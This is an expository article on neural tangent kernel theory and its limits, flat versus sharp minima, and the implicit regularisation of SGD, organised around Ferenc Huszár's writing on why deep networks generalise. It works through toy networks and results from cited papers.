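Suppose that inputs have 100 coordinates and the correct output depends only on the first. The limiting kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them, so it gives the first coordinate no special weight. Two inputs that agree in that coordinate but differ in the other 99 may count as dissimilar, and more training data doesn't change this. A finite network can increase the weights on the first coordinate, which makes such inputs similar under its new kernel. A model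 with a fixed kernel can still learn the function but may need many more examples.

Jacot and colleagues write that the lower layers of an infinitely wide network learn, meaning that the weights in those layers contribute to the change in output. But the activity of each hidden unit changes by a vanishing amount, so no unit starts to detect anything new.

Lee and colleagues found an effect of this in the flattened convolutional network. Because the same filters apply everywhere, shifting an image shifts the network's feature maps in the same way. This property might help the network recognise objects in new positions, but it has no effect on the output at infinite width. When they shifted the test images, the wide flattened network lost accuracy as quickly as the fully connected one. A narrower version trained with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

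A very wide network can still learn features if its output is scaled differently. If we divide the toy network's output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, and increase the step size to match, a typical weight has to change by 0.5 to raise the output by 1, however many units there are. The kernel then grows by about a quarter even in a very wide network. Early analyses of this scaling covered only one hidden layer. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* describes a later infinite-width limit by Greg Yang that learns features and outperforms both finite networks and fixed kernels. Yang could run it only on networks with very few layers or linear activations, because it is much harder to compute than the NTK.

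### Evidence from 2025 and recent uses

In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025), Liu, Tai and colleagues tested the equivalence under conditions that should favour it. They drew artificial data from a Gaussian process whose covariance was the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. In each of 50 trials, they used 1,000 examples with 15-dimensional inputs of length 1 and held out a third for testing. They compared kernel regression with ReLU networks that had one or two hidden layers of 10,000 units, trained by SGD at a small learning rate for 3,000 or 6,000 passes through the data.

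The networks' average test errors were 0.207 and 0.192, against 0.063 for the NTK that generated the data. No method can be expected to do better than this kernel, because it is the true covariance, but the networks should have matched it if the equivalence held. A kernel with no connection to neural networks also did better than the networks, with an error of 0.104. A second hidden layer reduced the network's error by 7% but barely changed the corresponding error of the generating NTK.

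Liu and colleagues conclude that the equivalence doesn't hold well in practice and blame the assumption of lazy training, but the experiment doesn't establish that cause. The theorem compares the kernel with a network at the end of training, and the closed-form solution shows that directions with small eigenvalues can take a very long time to learn. Even a perfectly lazy network would therefore have a higher error if training stopped too soon. Comparing the networks with kernel regression stopped at the same point and measuring how much the kernel changed during training would each help to separate the two explanations.

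One of their other arguments is mistaken. They found that $\Sigma$ predicted about as well as the NTK, and argue that this should be impossible if the equivalence holds, because $\Sigma$ describes untrained networks. But kernel regression with $\Sigma$ does learn from the data, and is equivalent to training the last layer. Two different kernels can also predict equally well without contradicting any theorem.

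Some recent methods avoid the question of whether the kernel stays constant during training by using the empirical NTK of a trained network. TRAK, the attribution method from the previous section, makes its linear approximation around the final weights instead of the initial ones. The kernel may have changed a great deal by the end of training, but the approximation only needs to describe small further changes to the model, such as those from removing a few training examples.

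### What defenders of the theory can reply

The theorems are useful even though they match practical networks poorly, because there are few exact results about how deep networks train. Sutherland's (2023) lecture notes, *Neural Tangent Kernels*, introduce the kernel as a setting in which one can prove that gradient descent finds a global optimum for certain deep networks. Researchers first proved this in several special cases and only later recognised their common structure. Lee and colleagues, who documented many of the failures, still considered wide networks the most promising direction for a theory of neural networks.

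The theory also provides a baseline, because a fixed kernel predicts what a network would do if it learned no features, and one can measure how far a real network departs from that prediction. Lee and colleagues used this comparison to attribute the fully connected network's poor performance mostly to random variation, and to rule out the same explanation for the pooled network's success.

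## How does the kernel fit with Huszár's other writing on generalisation?

If the kernel is fixed, a formula gives the function that training produces. Ordinary networks have no such formula. Many settings of their weights can fit the training data, and Huszár's writing about these networks since 2017 has focused on which of those settings training reaches.

The choice can matter a great deal. *Implicit regularisation of gradient algorithms*, a set of slides by Flammarion, Pillaud-Vivien and Pesme (2022), lists results for versions of an image classifier called ResNet-18. All of them fitted the training images perfectly.

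| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | about 72% |
| SGD | 85% |
| SGD with momentum | 89% |
| Gradient descent with momentum, data augmentation and a weight penalty | 87% |
| SGD with the same additions | 95% |

The 72% figure is the least certain, since it has two question marks after it in the slides. The first three methods differ only in how they update the weights, while augmentation changes the data and the weight penalty changes the loss.

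### Flat minima and short descriptions

In *Everything that Works Works Because it's Bayesian*, a May 2017 blog post, Huszár gives much of the credit for generalisation to SGD. The random-label experiment had shown that the network itself could fit even random labels. Keskar and colleagues had found that networks generalise better when SGD uses small batches, and Wilson and colleagues had found that they generalise less well with popular adaptive variants of SGD. The suggested reason was that SGD tends to find flat minima, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away, rather than sharp ones, where it rises quickly.

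Huszár links flatness to description length, an argument he traces to Hinton and van Camp in 1993 and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. At a flat minimum, rounding the weights coarsely adds little to the loss, so they can be written in fewer bits. If an error of $\delta$ in one weight adds $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$ to the loss, where $h$ is the curvature, then making $h$ 100 times larger means the weight has to be ten times more precise, which takes about 3.3 extra bits. There are few short descriptions, so one that fits a large dataset is unlikely to do so by luck.

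The post presents all this as a chance for Bayesians, who had long dismissed neural networks, to claim deep learning as their own. Huszár says at the end that the title, the introduction and part of the conclusion were "meant as a provocative joke". He also deleted a passage on Jeffreys priors, which don't depend on the parametrisation, because readers told him it was wrong. But he still pursued the connection between flatness and Bayesian inference in a 2022 workshop paper he co-wrote, "Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference", which is listed among his publications in ML Anthology's *Huszar, Ferenc*. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that deliberately looks for flat minima, and variational inference is a way of approximating a Bayesian posterior.

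### One function, flat or sharp

Dinh and colleagues (2017) had already raised a serious objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, arguing that most notions of flatness cannot directly explain generalisation in deep networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 changes the curvature of the loss without changing the output for any input.

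The toy network $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, trained on the single example $(1, 1)$, has the same property. When it fits the example, the trace of the Hessian, a common measure of sharpness, is $2(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. This is 4 at $w = (1, 1)$ and about 200 at $w = (10, 0.1)$, although both settings give $f(x) = x$.

The trace is also twice the NTK $k(1,1)$. More generally, if a network with one output fits all its data under squared error, the trace of the Hessian is twice the average of $k(x,x)$ over the training inputs. Flatness at such a minimum therefore means the kernel is small on the training data, and flatness depends on the parametrisation because the kernel does.

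Huszár accepted the objection in *The Generalization Mystery* (2018). He was also unconvinced by a fix from Li and colleagues, who rescaled the weights before plotting the loss, because it dealt with only one kind of reparametrisation. He suggested comparing the flatness of the average loss with the flatness of the loss on single batches. The average can be flat because every batch has a flat loss with its minimum in nearly the same place, or because many sharp losses with scattered minima average out. He expected minima of the first kind to generalise better, because they depend less on which data were sampled.

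He then tried to turn this into a formula. Take two random batches whose losses have gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$. Move the weights a short distance in the direction that most reduces the first loss, and ask how much worse this is for the second loss than the best move of the same length. To first order, the shortfall per unit of distance is

$$|g_2|\,(1 - \cos(g_1, g_2)).$$

If both gradients have length 2, this is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they are at right angles. The idea came from Léon Bottou's remark that going from one batch to another resembles going from training data to test data.

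A Reddit user soon pointed out that this measure isn't invariant either, because it depends on distance in the space of weights. In an update, Huszár proposed measuring how far the network's output distribution moves instead, and left readers to derive the new formula. The original measure also can't rank the perfectly fitting solutions that made generalisation a puzzle. If a network fits every training example with zero loss, all the batch gradients vanish and the measure is zero, however badly the network predicts new data.

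One can still defend flatness. Dinh and colleagues constructed sharp minima that generalise, which doesn't show that flat minima can fail to. SGD may also never reach weights as unequal as $(10, 0.1)$ from an ordinary initialisation. In the toy network, rescaling cannot bring the trace below $4|w_1w_2|$, so the flatness of a function's flattest version depends only on the function.

Researchers are still looking for a better measure. In *Flatness After All?*, Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) accept that networks can generalise at minima that are arbitrarily sharp by the usual measures, and instead propose a "soft rank" of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss is noticeably curved. The toy network has one such direction at both $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, so its soft rank hardly changes between them, while the trace grows fiftyfold.

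### How a training step widens the gap

In *Notes on "SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error"*, Huszár turns from the shape of the loss to the effect of a single training step. He explains the workshop paper named in the title, in which Roberts (2018) studies how much one step of gradient descent changes the generalisation gap on average.

Let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the average loss gradients on the training and test sets. A step moves the weights by $-\eta g_{\text{train}}$, so to first order

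$$\Delta L_{\text{train}} = -\eta\,|g_{\text{train}}|^2, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{test}} = -\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}.$$

Now average over random training and test sets with no examples in common, starting from fixed weights. Let $G$ be the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the gradient on one example. Because the two sets are independent, the average of $g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}}$ is $|G|^2$. The average of $|g_{\text{train}}|^2$ is larger, because a mean of $N$ random gradients also has some variance: it is $|G|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma/N$. The expected growth of the gap is therefore

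$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{test}} - \Delta L_{\text{train}}] = \frac{\eta}{N}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 50$, the training loss falls by 0.005 more than the test loss. If $|G|^2 = 2$, the test loss falls by 0.2 and the training loss by 0.205. Huszár takes this to mean that gradient descent is a "safe way" to learn when the gradients vary little, because the training set then gives nearly the same gradient as the test set would.

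The derivation doesn't mention the NTK, but one can rewrite it in terms of the kernel. For a network with one output, the inner product of two examples' loss gradients is the NTK between them times their two loss derivatives, as in TracIn. So

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(x)^2\, k(x,x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell'(x)\,\ell'(x')\,k(x,x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent examples and $\ell'(x)$ is the loss derivative at $x$. The first term is the average effect of a step on the example it used, and the second is the average effect on a fresh one. For Huszár's look-up table the second term is zero unless the same input comes up twice, so almost all the progress on the training set widens the gap. A kernel that carries corrections over to other inputs in the right direction keeps the gap small.

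Huszár objects that the calculation treats the starting weights as independent of the training data. They are independent if every step uses new examples, but in practice training goes through the same data many times. He concludes that "the whole argument fails" because the weights then depend on the data, so the training and test gradients no longer have the same distribution.

Adding the first step's increase again for every later step can greatly overestimate the gap, as a model with one parameter shows. Let $\theta$ estimate the mean of a quantity with variance 50 from 1,000 examples, and let the loss be half the squared error. Then $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma = 50$, and with $\eta = 0.1$ the first step widens the expected gap by 0.005, as the formula predicts. As training continues on the same data, $\theta$ settles at the sample mean and the gap levels off at 0.05. Adding 0.005 for every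 step would give 0.5 after 100 steps, which is ten times too much.

Roberts acknowledges the problem in part. He notes that training and test gradients quickly diverge as a model overfits, and adds a term for the difference between their means. (The paper gives this term the wrong sign. By his own formula for a single step, it should be $\eta\, G_{\text{train}}\cdot(G_{\text{train}} - G_{\text{test}})$.) He argues that his main result still holds because the original term is still there. That seems too optimistic, since the averages behind the result also assume fixed starting weights.

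His main result compares two full-batch steps with two SGD steps that each use a different half of the data. To leading order, SGD behaves like gradient descent on the original loss plus a quarter of the expected one-step growth in the gap. SGD therefore tends to avoid regions where the gradients of different examples differ.

### What finite steps add

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021), the subject of a 2021 blog post by Huszár, derives a similar penalty without needing fresh data. It starts from the observation that the learning rate with the best test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss. Large steps must therefore help in some way that gradient flow leaves out.

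Full-batch gradient descent is the simpler case. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, showed that its steps stay close to gradient flow on a modified loss,

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,|\nabla L|^2.$$

For example, take $L = \tfrac12\theta^2$, start at $\theta = 1$ and let $\eta = 0.2$. One gradient descent step takes $\theta$ to 0.8. Gradient flow over the same time only gets to 0.819, because the slope decreases as $\theta$ shrinks. On the modified loss, gradient flow reaches 0.803.

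For SGD that goes through the data in random order, Smith and colleagues proved that the average path over one pass follows a modified loss with a penalty on every batch:

$$\tilde L = L + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^m |\nabla L_j|^2,$$

where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$ and $m$ is the number of batches. The average of the squared batch gradients equals $|\nabla L|^2$ plus the variance between batches. SGD therefore penalises disagreement between batches, which is close to what Huszár had proposed in 2018 as a sign of poor generalisation. When each batch is half of a large dataset, the variance part of the penalty has the same form and size as the one Roberts found.

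This result avoids Huszár's objection because it holds the training set fixed and averages only over the order of the examples. But for the same reason it doesn't cover test data. Whether the penalty improves generalisation has to be tested by experiment, and Smith and colleagues found that adding it explicitly to the loss can raise test accuracy when the learning rate is small. The theorem also requires a small learning rate, though not an infinitesimal one.

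One can watch the effect of finite steps in the toy network. Start $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ at $w = (2, 0)$ and train on $(1,1)$ with squared error:

| Step size | Final $w_1$ | Final $w_2$ | Final kernel $k(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.06 | 0.49 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.50 | 4.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.83 | 0.55 | 3.65 |

Gradient flow keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ at its initial value of 4, whereas each finite step multiplies it by $1 - (\eta\ell')^2$, making the weights more equal. Larger steps end at a flatter minimum, but the prediction is $f(x) = x$ in every row, so the flatter minimum is no better.

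Flatness begins to matter when there are several inputs. If each input coordinate has its own pair of weights, so that $f(x) = \sum_i u_i v_i x_i$, many functions fit a small dataset. When the coordinates have similar scales, the flattest solutions are those with the smallest sum of absolute slopes, $\sum_i |u_iv_i|$, and most of their slopes are usually zero or close to it. Preferring flat solutions therefore helps when only a few inputs matter. Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion studied these networks, called diagonal linear networks, using a continuous-time version of SGD. They proved that the noise leads to a solution with better generalisation properties than the one gradient flow finds, and that the effect is stronger when the training loss converges more slowly.

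None of these preferences can affect the result when the kernel is fixed, because every step, whatever batch it uses, moves the weights along some combination of the same gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x_i, \theta_0)$. These steps can reach only one function that fits the data perfectly. Under squared error, gradient descent, SGD and SGD with momentum would all reach that function, so a fixed kernel cannot explain test accuracies of 72%, 85% and 89%. The comparison is not exact, because image classifiers are usually trained with a different loss, but it suggests that the infinite-width theory leaves out much of what Huszár wanted to explain.

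### Preferences that don't come from SGD

The 2017 post probably overstated SGD's role in generalisation. A ReLU network with one input computes a piecewise linear function, which could zigzag wildly between data points. Williams and colleagues found that wide networks with one hidden layer don't do this when trained by gradient descent, and that the curve they learn depends on the scale of the initial weights. In the kernel regime, where the breakpoints between linear pieces barely move, the network approximates a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the points. In the "active" regime, the breakpoints move during training, and the result is closer to straight segments joining the points.

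Some of the preference is there before training begins. Louis and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with random weights tend to compute functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program for a function. For example, among functions that take several true-or-false inputs and return true or false, one that always returns true has a very short program, and so does one that copies its first input. A table filled in by coin flips generally has no program much shorter than the table itself. The finding brings back the argument from description length without its main weakness, because the complexity of a function doesn't depend on how a network parametrises it.

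Such preferences can also be harmful. Huh and colleagues found that deeper networks tend to learn internal representations with few dimensions, which may be why they fit even a linear function poorly when it needs many.

Goldblum and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers, the networks behind language models, favour strings that are easy to compress. In March of that year Huszár applied the same line of thought to language models in a post called "We May Be Surprised Again". He gave up an argument he had found persuasive, that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is the wrong objective for producing useful abilities. Two models can predict ordinary text equally well and still respond very differently to a prompt unlike anything in that text, so the objective alone doesn't determine what a trained model can do. In accepting the old argument, Huszár had ignored the inductive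 biases of training, which help determine which of these models training produces. He conceded that these biases are barely understood.
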